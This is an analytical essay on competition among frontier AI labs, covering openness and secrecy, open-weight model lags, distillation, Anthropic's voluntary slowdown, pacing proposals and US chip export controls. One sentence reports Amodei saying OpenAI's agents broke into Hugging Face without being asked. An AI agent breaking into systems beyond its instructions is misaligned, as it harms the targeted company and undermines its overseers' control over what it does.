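A lab that wants to stay ahead of its competitors has a reason to hide what it learns. Secrecy slows progress because rivals have to rediscover each result, but it also protects the lead that makes racing worthwhile. If labs published everything, each could build on the others' work, but none would gain much by getting a result first.

Suppose AGI needed 24 discoveries and each of two labs made one a month. If they worked in secret and discovered the same things, they would need 24 months. If they published at once and divided the problems between them, they would need 12. But if publication also removed their reason to hurry, so that each did half as much research, they would need 24 months again. Openness speeds up progress only if the duplicate work it avoids is greater than the research the labs cut.

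### Sharing ideas and paying for them

The best-known analysis of openness in AI is Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He uses "openness" mainly to mean releasing code promptly and publishing algorithms and ideas freely. In the short run, this lets more people use existing methods, but Bostrom expected the gain to be small because so much was already public.

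Over a longer period, openness also affects how much companies invest. A company that can't keep an idea to itself earns less from it, and may decide not to pay for the research. But companies would still have some reasons to invest. Copying an idea takes time, so whoever has it first still gets a short monopoly. Companies need their own researchers to understand what others publish, and talented researchers prefer employers who let them publish, because papers build their reputations. Openness also saves money that labs would have spent repeating each other's work.

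Bostrom concluded that a single lab that chose to publish more would probably speed up AI, especially if it worked on theory. He thought a rule making every lab more open could either speed up AI or slow it down by reducing investment across the field. He did not expect a small increase in openness to change the pace much in either case.

Bostrom was more worried about the end of the race. If everyone has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate the labs, so more of them will be close to the front. He imagines a leader that needs six more months to make a finished system controllable. A leader that is a year ahead can take those months, but one that is a few weeks ahead could take them only by letting a less careful rival go first. Openness also helps small groups, because a small team might win by adding one last idea to what everyone already knows. In a closed field,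 a lab has to make every discovery itself, which favours large organisations.

### If every lab published at once

Gan comes to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In his main model, labs keep their findings private, and three racing labs accept another month of delay only if it lowers the cumulative hazard of catastrophe by

Nr + k(N − 1)p = 0.75% + 7.5% = 8.25%,

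where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate and the second term comes from the contest for the prize. Gan then supposes that every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, so that they all work from one shared frontier. How fast it moves depends on the average of their research shares:

z = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N)/N.

The first step removes the contest by having every discovery move all the labs forward together, so no lab can improve its odds of winning by working harder. The term k(N − 1)p disappears, which leaves Nr, or 0.75%.

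The second step removes the incentive to ignore danger that falls on others. When labs work separately, each gets the whole benefit of its own earlier arrival but counts only a third of the danger it creates. With a shared frontier, a lab that raises its research share by a small amount d raises the average by only d/N. If τ is the number of months saved per unit of research and H′ is the hazard added, the lab gains rτd/N from earlier arrival and loses H′d/N from extra danger. Both are divided by N, so N cancels, and the lab stops speeding up when

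H′/τ = r.

The left-hand side is the value of a month, and r is 0.25%. The same condition applies under a common rule that binds every lab. In Gan's main calibration, it lengthens the takeoff period from 18 to 69 months.

This result leaves out the main way openness speeds up research. Because the shared frontier depends on the average research share, three labs that pool their findings move no faster than one lab working alone at the same share. If their contributions added up instead, and they kept putting half their compute into research, they would finish in about 12.5 months. Labs that behaved as Gan assumes would each respond by doing less. But labs that hurry for reasons outside the model, such as revenue from customers, might keep their pace and finish five or six months sooner. In the model, openness slows labs only because they fear a shared catastrophe, so labs that saw little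 danger would have much less reason to wait.

Gan names three ways in which real publication falls short of his ideal. First, labs may publish late, and a six-month delay would let one lab get up to six months ahead. With Gan's contest strength, a six-month lead over two equally advanced rivals raises a lab's chance of winning the prize from 33% to 44%. Second, labs may keep some research private, which gives them a reason to speed up again. Third, foreign rivals can read what domestic labs publish, an effect the model leaves out.

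These limits help reconcile Gan with Bostrom. If every finding were public immediately, no lab could get ahead, so there would be nothing to race for. With partial openness, labs stay close but one can still win. In Kassab and Xie's experimental races, players tried hardest when they were level, so a partly open field could progress faster than a completely open or completely closed one.

### Secret patents

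During the Second World War, the US Patent Office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 applications secret, about one in every 25 that it received. An inventor who disclosed a secret invention risked a $10,000 fine, two years in prison and the loss of the patent. The office cancelled nearly all the remaining orders on 30 November 1945, so an invention from 1940 might have been secret for years, but one from 1945 for only a few months.

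*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) used this difference to measure how secrecy affects later research. It compared secret patents from early and late in the war, measuring each against ordinary patents of the same type and year. A direct comparison of secret and ordinary patents would have been misleading, because officials chose the more important inventions to keep secret. Among patents from firms without wartime research contracts, secret ones filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited by later patents than those filed in 1940, and received about 1.65 times as many citations.

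Patents that officials considered for secrecy but did not restrict show no such pattern, which makes it more likely that secrecy was the cause. Gross also found no effect among firms with wartime contracts. These firms could ask permission to share secret inventions with one another, so some of the knowledge still spread.

Most of the missing citations would have come from patents filed three or four years later, and the difference then faded. Secrecy therefore seems to have delayed follow-on work without permanently suppressing the ideas. The effect on firms lasted longer, as those with a large share of secret patents in a field were less likely to patent there again, even in the late 1950s.

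Secrecy harms an AI lab less than the wartime secrecy orders harmed the firms subject to them. Those orders could stop a firm from selling its invention as well as describing it. Gross searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for new terms from the titles of wartime chemical patents, and found almost none from secret patents in the 1944 and 1946 editions. Du Pont may have been holding back its own inventions, or licensing and selling fewer from outside the company. OpenAI can keep a method secret and still sell the model made with it, so it has little reason to abandon the field. The finding that secrecy delayed other people's work is more relevant to AI.

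### Private genes

The race to sequence the human genome provides a second test. Celera released its draft in 2001 but charged for access, and drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year. Academics could use the data free for non-commercial work, but anyone who wanted to sell a product based on the data had to negotiate a licence. These restrictions ended for each gene once the public project had sequenced it too, which was expected to happen by 2003.

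*Intellectual property rights and innovation* (Williams, 2012) compared 1,682 Celera genes with the rest of the 27,882 genes then known. By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on each Celera gene, compared with 2.1 on other genes sequenced in the same year. Companies and hospitals offered diagnostic tests for 3% of the Celera genes and 5.4% of the others.

Those differences exaggerate the effect of the restrictions, because the public project had started with genes of known medical value. Williams therefore also tracked individual genes over time and found that research on a gene increased once its restrictions ended. She also compared Celera genes that became public in 2002 with those that became public in 2003. Scientists had shown similar interest in both groups beforehand. The 2003 genes soon attracted as many new papers per year as the 2002 genes, but knowledge about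 them stayed roughly a year behind. Overall, Williams estimates that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30%.

The loss looks small compared with the time that competition may have saved. If each year of restriction delayed research on a gene by a year, the average delay across all 27,882 genes was about one month. The public project finished about 2.4 years ahead of its original schedule. If Celera's entry caused more than about a month of that gain, it saved more time than the restrictions lost. Williams notes that her results don't measure the overall effect of Celera's entry.

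Celera did little damage partly because its restrictions covered only 6% of genes, and only for a year or two. The public project released everything else as it went along. By contrast, no public project in AI publishes the methods behind the best models.

### How AI labs became more secretive

When Bostrom wrote his paper, researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's large language models, and OpenAI used it for its first GPT model the following year. This is probably the clearest case of openness speeding up progress at the frontier itself, because OpenAI soon produced better language models than Google. It also taught Google how much it could lose by publishing.

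OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, the sources of its training data and the amount of compute used. The report on GPT-4, in March 2023, gave none of these. OpenAI cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. In September 2024 the company released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, but hid the model's full reasoning from users, again partly for competitive reasons.

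Google became less open about its research after ChatGPT came out. The Washington Post reported in 2023 that Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, had told staff to share papers only after the company turned the work into products. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. One researcher there couldn't imagine the company publishing the transformer paper now. A former employee told the newspaper that being unable to publish could ruin a researcher's career, which supports Bostrom's point about reputations.

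Scores on Epoch AI's index rose faster after labs began publishing less, but this doesn't show that secrecy did little harm. Labs were also buying far more compute, and progress might have been faster still if they had shared their methods. Researchers who move between companies also carry ideas with them, so a lab's methods may spread even when it doesn't publish them.

The first reasoning models give some idea of how long secrecy can protect a lead. OpenAI didn't explain how it trained o1-preview, yet DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model ten weeks later. The full version, R1, followed in January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview. Rivals knew from OpenAI's announcement that the approach worked, which may have been as useful to them as some of the missing details. DeepSeek may also have started before the announcement, in which case OpenAI's secrecy delayed DeepSeek by less than 130 days.

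### How far open-weight models trail

Releasing a model's weights is less open than publishing how to build it, because the developer may hide the training data and much of the method. But open-weight models still provide some evidence of how quickly followers can catch up.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. Other estimates come from Epoch AI, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. One of the longest lags is on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly,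 listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

| What the estimate measures | Source | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, best open-weight model, December 2026 | Raschka | 93 days |
| General ability, best American open-weight model, December 2026 | Raschka | 177 days |
| General ability, average from January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| Length of tasks that models can complete | Mozilla | 4.4 months |
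| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | Barry | 6–7 months |
| Furniture assembly, September 2026 | Epoch AI | About 7 months |

Three months is therefore at the short end of the current estimates. Some of the variation comes from the tests, because developers can train a model on material that resembles a well-known public test, which raises its score by more than its general ability. Estimates also depend on when the gap is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and the gap grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears.

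Epoch AI's average gap of 8 points also suggests a lag longer than four months. The best score on its index has been rising by about 14 points a year, so 8 points represents nearly seven months of progress. A backward-looking lag measures how long ago closed models passed the open model's level, not how long open models will take to reach closed models' current level.

The lag hasn't grown or shrunk steadily. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release in July 2024, according to Raschka, compared with 130 days for R1 and 95 for Moonshot's Kimi K3. Epoch AI had earlier put the average at three months, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a slight widening since October 2025. Mozilla is more optimistic about open models, estimating that the task lengths they can handle double every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would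 catch up in about 11 months. But METR's more recent figure for the best public models is a doubling every 3.6 months, which would leave open models no closer.

A short lag between the leading models and open-weight models shows that followers learn quickly, but not whether the leaders are progressing any faster. If every lab's research slowed by half, open-weight models might still be four months behind. The comparison also covers only public models, and leading labs may have reached the same scores months earlier in private.

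### What DeepSeek changed

DeepSeek's releases are a useful test because the company published unusually detailed papers along with its weights. Its V2 model, in May 2024, helped start a price war in China. Within weeks Alibaba cut the price of one model by 97%, and Baidu made two of its models free. R1 then undercut American prices. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens of output, compared with $60 for OpenAI's o1. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.)

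Eleven days after R1 came out, OpenAI released o3-mini at $4.40 per million output tokens and gave free users access to a reasoning model for the first time. DeepSeek may have affected the model's price or who could use it, but not the decision to build it, since Sam Altman had announced three days before R1 that o3-mini would arrive within a couple of weeks.

Other developers learned from DeepSeek's methods. DeepSeek described in its R1 paper how to train a reasoning model by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The AI company Hugging Face began an open reproduction within days. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, used a design very similar to DeepSeek V3's. These developers saved the time of working out the same methods themselves.

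We know much less about what the frontier labs learned from DeepSeek. OpenAI and Google already had reasoning models, and labs that keep their methods secret don't disclose which ideas they borrowed. V3 was cheap to train, with DeepSeek putting the cost of the final run at about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and failed experiments. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that this was roughly in line with the existing decline in costs. If a frontier lab copied some of DeepSeek's techniques, it could have used the savings to train a stronger model, but outsiders can't measure that gain.

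DeepSeek changed some companies' plans, at least in public. Altman called it invigorating to have a new competitor, promised to "pull up some releases", and said that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open models. OpenAI later took part in open development while keeping its best model closed. In August 2025 it released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that scored 140.8 on Epoch AI's index, and two days later it released GPT-5, a closed model that scored nine points higher.

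Investors briefly thought that cheap models would reduce demand for chips, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value on 27 January 2025. But the large American companies didn't cut their spending plans, and Meta raised its own in April. The trend in the best scores didn't visibly change after R1 either. Altman's promise is evidence that DeepSeek led to some products being released sooner, but there is little evidence so far that it sped up progress at the frontier.

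That could change as open models become better substitutes for closed ones. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. They think newer models such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that brought Anthropic over $65 billion in annual revenue. If customers switch to cheaper models, the leading labs will have less money for research. They may also hurry to stay ahead, because a model only as good as a free one is hard to sell. The studies of British industries found both reactions. Closely matched firms invested more as competition got tougher, and weaker firms invested less.

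### Learning from a model's answers

A lab can learn from a closed model without its weights or a paper about it. In distillation, developers collect a strong model's answers and train another model to produce similar ones. Labs often distill their own models into smaller versions. Distilling a competitor's model is controversial because the major American labs' terms of service forbid customers from using the answers to build rival products.

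In March 2023 a Stanford team spent less than $600 to train a small Meta model on 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model. The resulting model, called Alpaca, gave answers that seemed impressively similar to those of the OpenAI model. Later that year, however, Arnav Gudibande and colleagues reported in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* that such copies mostly learned the original's style and showed little improvement on tasks that the copied examples didn't cover.

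Distillation works better when the examples include a model's reasoning. DeepSeek's paper on R1 compared two ways of improving the same medium-sized model from Alibaba. Training it by trial and error brought its score on a difficult high-school mathematics competition to 47.0%. Training it on examples that R1 had produced brought it to 72.6%, still below R1's own score of 79.8%. DeepSeek concluded that going beyond the current limits might still require stronger base models and more trial-and-error training.

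OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. DeepSeek later said that it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's answers, though its data included web pages that contained some of them. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 of those exchanges to DeepSeek.

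If the accusations are correct, distillation partly explains why open models lag only slightly behind closed ones, and the followers' speed depends on the leaders. A lab that saves a year by copying can't keep saving time this way once it has caught up, because there is no better model to copy. It could then use the chips and researchers this freed up for original work, so distillation might eventually speed up progress at the frontier.

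Leading labs could slow copying by sharing less. OpenAI's decision to hide o1's reasoning made the model harder to copy, but also harder for outside researchers to study. A lab that feared copying could keep its best model for its own research and sell only weaker ones. That would protect its lead but reduce its revenue, and competitors would know even less about how far ahead it was.

### Misjudging a rival

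Secrecy can intensify a race even if it protects no useful discovery, because people who can't see a rival's progress have to guess. In early 1960, American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have 140 to 200 long-range missiles ready to launch by the middle of 1961. In September 1961, analysts using satellite photographs estimated that it had only 10 to 25 launchers. The supposed "missile gap" had already become an issue in the 1960 presidential election, and the United States went on to build a thousand Minuteman missiles. The episode shows how badly a government can misjudge a secretive opponent, but it doesn't show how much fear speeds up research, because the competition was over numbers of weapons.

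Abraham and colleagues' model shows how doubt could start a race between cautious rivals. In the earlier example with a shared cost of 30, a country does best if both keep to the baseline pace. Let s be the probability it assigns to its rival secretly accelerating. Its expected payoff is 60(1 − s) + 10s = 60 − 50s if it keeps to the baseline and 50(1 − s) + 30s = 50 − 20s if it accelerates. Accelerating is better when s is above one third. A country could therefore start racing even if it thought its rival was probably not racing, and the rival might then do the same.

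AI companies face a similar problem, because a competitor's best public model may be months behind its best private one. A lab that sees a release four months ahead of its own work might guess the true gap is eight months. Hidden capabilities also make mutual restraint harder to sustain, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

But uncertainty about a rival can also slow a lab down. A lab that greatly overestimates its rival may give up, as players who fell behind in the experimental races tended to do. Secrecy can also make a rival look weaker than it is, which reduces the pressure on others until its work becomes public. China looked weaker in the official supercomputer rankings because some of its machines were unlisted, and many American investors paid little attention to DeepSeek until R1 came out.

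A lab could correct some of these mistakes by disclosing what its models can do without explaining how it built them. Competitors would learn how far ahead it was, but they would still have to make the discoveries themselves. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models teams that can gain speed by taking fewer precautions. In this model, the danger rises when teams know more about one another's capabilities, partly because teams that know they are nearly level have the most to gain from taking fewer precautions. Disclosure should therefore slow a race driven by exaggerated fear, but it could speed up one in which the rivals are close.

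## What happens when a competitor slows down or is held back

If labs hurry mainly because of their rivals, they should ease off when a rival slows down. Anthropic voluntarily delayed its next model in November 2026, giving other labs a chance to do so. The United States has also held back Chinese labs since October 2022 by restricting their access to advanced chips. Neither case was planned as an experiment, but they come closer than most evidence to showing how less competition would affect the pace of AI.

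### Anthropic's delay

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support international work on ways to slow AI development. They wrote that every company and country faced intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for slower AI development that September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He said that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mostly because it was helping to build its successors, and that OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. Amodei thought that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed placing outside evaluators in every lab, setting common limits among companies in democratic countries,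 and seeking agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the outside evaluators.

Anthropic went further on 30 November, when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier before using it in research on better models. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had also paused general releases of new frontier models and was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, in addition to dozens who had already moved.

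Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. He also said the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months (both quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

### How six weeks become three days

The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's delay of one training run from November to January will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The estimate comes from the group's model of how AI speeds up AI research, in which Anthropic's researchers keep looking for better methods during the delay. The January run can use what they find, so the new AI model arrives late but is better than the November version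 would have been.

Anthropic still loses some progress because its researchers wait longer for the new model's help. The estimated loss of two to three days is 5 to 7% of the six-week delay, the same as if all of the research had gone 5 to 7% slower during that time.

The 14-day wait matters more if Anthropic keeps it up, because it applies to every new model. Lifland modelled waits that begin in January 2027 and cover even small improvements, an assumption he calls generous. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence:

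| Wait before a new model can help with research | Delay to a superhuman AI researcher | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The delay can be longer than the wait because each model helps to build the next. Suppose that the pace of research is proportional to the ability of the AI that researchers use, and that without a wait it would double every six months. If researchers can use only AI that is at least L months old, the growth rate g satisfies

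g = (ln 2 / 6) × e^(−gL).

For a two-month wait, the growth rate g is about 0.0955 a month, so the pace doubles every 7.3 months. Four doublings then take 29 months instead of 24, so the wait causes a five-month delay. Gould and Bostock still conclude that Amodei's proposals would not provide the extra year or two he wants, because researchers can keep working with an only slightly worse model.

Moving staff out of capabilities research could slow Anthropic down more than postponing the training run. If those staff had supplied a tenth of the labour in that research, Tadepalli's formula for software progress implies that progress would be about 6% slower with the same compute, so a year's work would take about three weeks longer. The tenth is an invented figure, and AI could replace some of the lost labour.

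Some critics doubt that Anthropic has given up much. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have used its chips for later stages of training anyway. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected to the September essay, arguing that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's public share sale, which went ahead in November.

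Amodei recommends a law requiring all labs to wait 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long as Anthropic is waiting. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors who want Anthropic to keep up with its rivals. Anthropic may also have chosen a short wait because it is still testing the idea, and Amodei has said the wait could get longer.

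### What rivals did

Goertzel (2026) recounts in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* that Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly supported the call in Amodei's September essay, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did so more cautiously. But a lab gives up nothing by supporting a general slowdown until it has to slow down itself.

OpenAI lost time that autumn, though not by choice. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed it by weeks to months. Anthropic still released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, but that model must have been well advanced before OpenAI's troubles, and Anthropic postponed its next training run the same month. The timing of the postponement fits the idea that a lab can slow down without falling behind when a rival is delayed, but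 also Amodei's explanation that Anthropic wanted a higher standard of safety.

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that labs slow down together by agreeing not to go below a certain perplexity until researchers had better ways to monitor AI. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts text better. Pachocki made the proposal in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), where he also published OpenAI's internal perplexity measurements. He acknowledged that the measurements would show competitors where OpenAI stood, but thought that shared safety measures were more urgent.

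Labs would first have to agree on how to measure perplexity. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split words into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Each token is then easier to predict, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic look closer to the limit than it was. Labs could also cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite because it would assign zero probability to every Z in the test.

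Larsen and colleagues still support a limit, but they warn that labs would keep finding better algorithms while it lasted. A lab that broke the agreement could use all those algorithms at once and return to nearly where it would have been without the limit. The AI Futures Project estimates such a short delay for Anthropic because of the same catch-up effect.

It is too early to know whether any lab has slowed down because Anthropic did. Constantin notes that the day before Amodei's second essay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in Gemini's performance. Amodei argues that rivals do copy good practices, partly because Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. This might work for a safety practice that takes little effort, but a rival that copied a six-week delay would also lose time. Amodei admits a tension in the strategy,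 since a leading company has more influence over the others but "being ahead also accelerates the field".

### Lawsuits and governments

Competition law makes a joint slowdown harder than separate ones. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They alleged that the company leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that labs could discuss safety, but Altman said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

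The suit may fail, but even a weak case gives companies a reason not to discuss how fast they plan to develop AI. Gan notes that the Justice Department judges some joint standards case by case, weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. Gan also suggests treating a limit on research differently from an agreement on prices. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce asked in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

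The White House pushed back against Amodei's first essay, according to Goertzel. On 29 September it announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six AI and chip companies had signed. Each company promised to set up internal controls and a team to check that they work, hire an outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and does not mention the speed of development. By December the companies had agreed to hire their auditors before the end of the year, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

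The US and China have taken a smaller step. In his second essay, Amodei welcomes White House moves, announced around a state visit in September, to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. A hotline might help contain an accident, but it doesn't require anyone to slow AI development.

### One lab's restraint and a common rule

Gan's model of three racing labs suggests that one lab's restraint would have little effect on the others. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan has one lab cut its research share from 50% and lets the other two respond. The table compares the result with a rule that imposes the same cut on all three. Gan's formula for arrival dates gives the takeoff periods. Without any cut, the takeoff period is 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%.

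| Research share after the cut | Rivals' share if one lab cuts | Rivals' takeoff period | Takeoff period if all three cut | Chance of catastrophe if one cuts | Chance of catastrophe if all three cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 20 months | 69 months | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 18.7 months | 33 months | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 18.5 months | 28 months | 68% | 52% |

If one of the three labs almost stops its research, this delays the most capable AI by only two months. It reduces risk by about 27% as much as the same cut by all three labs would, mostly because one of the three sources of danger has nearly disappeared.

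The rivals slow down slightly because each now has almost an even chance of winning. In the original race, a month's lead was worth 2.75% of a lab's expected stake in the industry. With two serious contenders, each has more to lose, and a month's lead is worth about 2.5%. If the prize were smaller compared with what every surviving lab keeps, a modest cut by one lab would instead lead the others to speed up.

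Each lab in this model chooses one research share for the whole takeoff period, so the model can't directly represent a six-week delay. But if rivals lose only two months when a competitor nearly stops for years, they should lose very little when a competitor postpones one training run. All three labs would have to cut their research share from 50% to about 7.7% to get the extra year that Amodei hopes for. A voluntary promise to do so wouldn't hold in the model, because each lab would gain by breaking it.

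The White House accord doesn't slow the race in Gan's model because it leaves each lab free to choose its research share. A month's lead is worth as much as before, so the labs still choose 50%. The accord's audits might lead them to spend more on safety, but that could make them faster. When Gan requires every lab to put 25% of its compute into safety instead of 5%, the lower risk leads them to put all the rest into research, leaving no compute for customers. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53.6%, but by the same arrival formula the takeoff period shortens from 18 months to just under 16.

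Real labs couldn't stop serving customers, whose payments fund the labs' chips, so the actual speed-up would probably be smaller. Like Gan's finding on open publication, the result also depends on the assumption that labs hold back mainly because they fear a catastrophe.

### Whether the United States can afford to slow down

American labs often say they can't slow down much because of China. Avi Parrack of the research organisation Forethought argues that they have more room to slow down than they think, because the main American advantage is compute. He estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart.

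Parrack estimates that a lab with 3.5 times its rival's compute does research about 1.9 times as fast when both have equally good AI, because extra compute brings diminishing returns. Gan's assumption that quadrupling research compute doubles the pace gives a similar result (√3.5 ≈ 1.9). An American lab with this advantage could then match its Chinese rival's pace using less than a third of its own compute, and use the rest for safety, security and customers.

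The United States would also be running far more AI. If China put half of its compute into research and American labs together spent the same amount, the United States would have (9 − 0.5)/0.5 = 17 times as much left for everything else. If three American labs each spent that amount separately, the ratio would still be 15. Parrack thinks this would let the United States use several AI defenders against every Chinese AI attacker.

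He adds that a steadier pace might cause no delay if it avoided accidents like OpenAI's. It would also give labs time to protect their models from theft. Without that protection, a lead of a few months may be worth little.

Parrack considers what would happen if China pooled its compute and the United States couldn't. He estimates that the United States has nine times as much compute as China, so an American lab with more than a ninth of the American total would still have more than all of China. A lab with a fifth would have 1.8 times as much as China, enough to work about 1.3 times as fast. That lead is much smaller than nine to one, and the lab could easily lose it if it also set aside compute for safety and customers.

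Another objection is that export controls might fail while American labs were going slowly, which would be serious because the argument depends on China having far fewer chips. But Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that if American labs slowed down, China would too, because its companies would have weaker American models to distil and less valuable secrets to steal.

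Parrack also asks what would happen if the United States misjudged the pace and China pulled ahead. His figures suggest that American labs could shift compute back to research and catch up, and that the United States could still run about nine times as much AI as China if their models were equally good. This is less reassuring if a small lead in capability could quickly become a decisive one, as Shulman and Armstrong feared.

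The estimate of 1.9 doesn't fit easily with the record so far. If American labs did research almost twice as fast, Chinese models should have fallen steadily further behind. But Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, have since stayed within a few months of the frontier. Chinese labs have probably made up much of the difference by learning from American models and papers. If so, American labs that slowed to the pace of China's own research would lose part of their lead at first, but Chinese labs would have less to copy as they caught up.

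If Parrack is right about the size of the advantage, competition with China can't explain all of the American labs' hurry. Labs that worried only about China could spend nearly four years on research that now takes them two and still keep pace with Chinese labs' own work. The rest of the pressure would have to come from customers, investors or other American labs. But Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China.

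### Chip export controls

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia then sold China the H800, a version of its H100 that exchanged data with other chips more slowly, until the government restricted that too in October 2023. The Trump administration stopped sales of a weaker chip, the H20, in April 2025, but allowed them again that summer and in December agreed to let Nvidia sell China the much more powerful H200.

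Chinese companies have described the controls as a constraint. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. Tencent said in late 2025 that it would spend less on equipment that year than planned because of the limited supply of AI chips. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical leader of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's compute, whereas OpenAI could devote a huge amount to research. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American labs within three to five years at 20% or less.

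Not all of the shortage comes from the controls. Fitzgerald's figures imply that four American companies spent about $114 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2025, more than Bank of America's estimate of Chinese AI investment for the whole year. So Chinese companies would probably have had far less compute than American ones even if Nvidia had been free to sell them its best chips. But they might have invested more if they could have bought them.

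The controls have also not fully blocked Chinese access to AI chips. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in the previous year, with a median estimate of 140,000. Chinese labs could also legally rent Nvidia chips in other countries' data centres.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to limit such rentals. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) said Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a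 year or more if it loses all access to overseas data centres.

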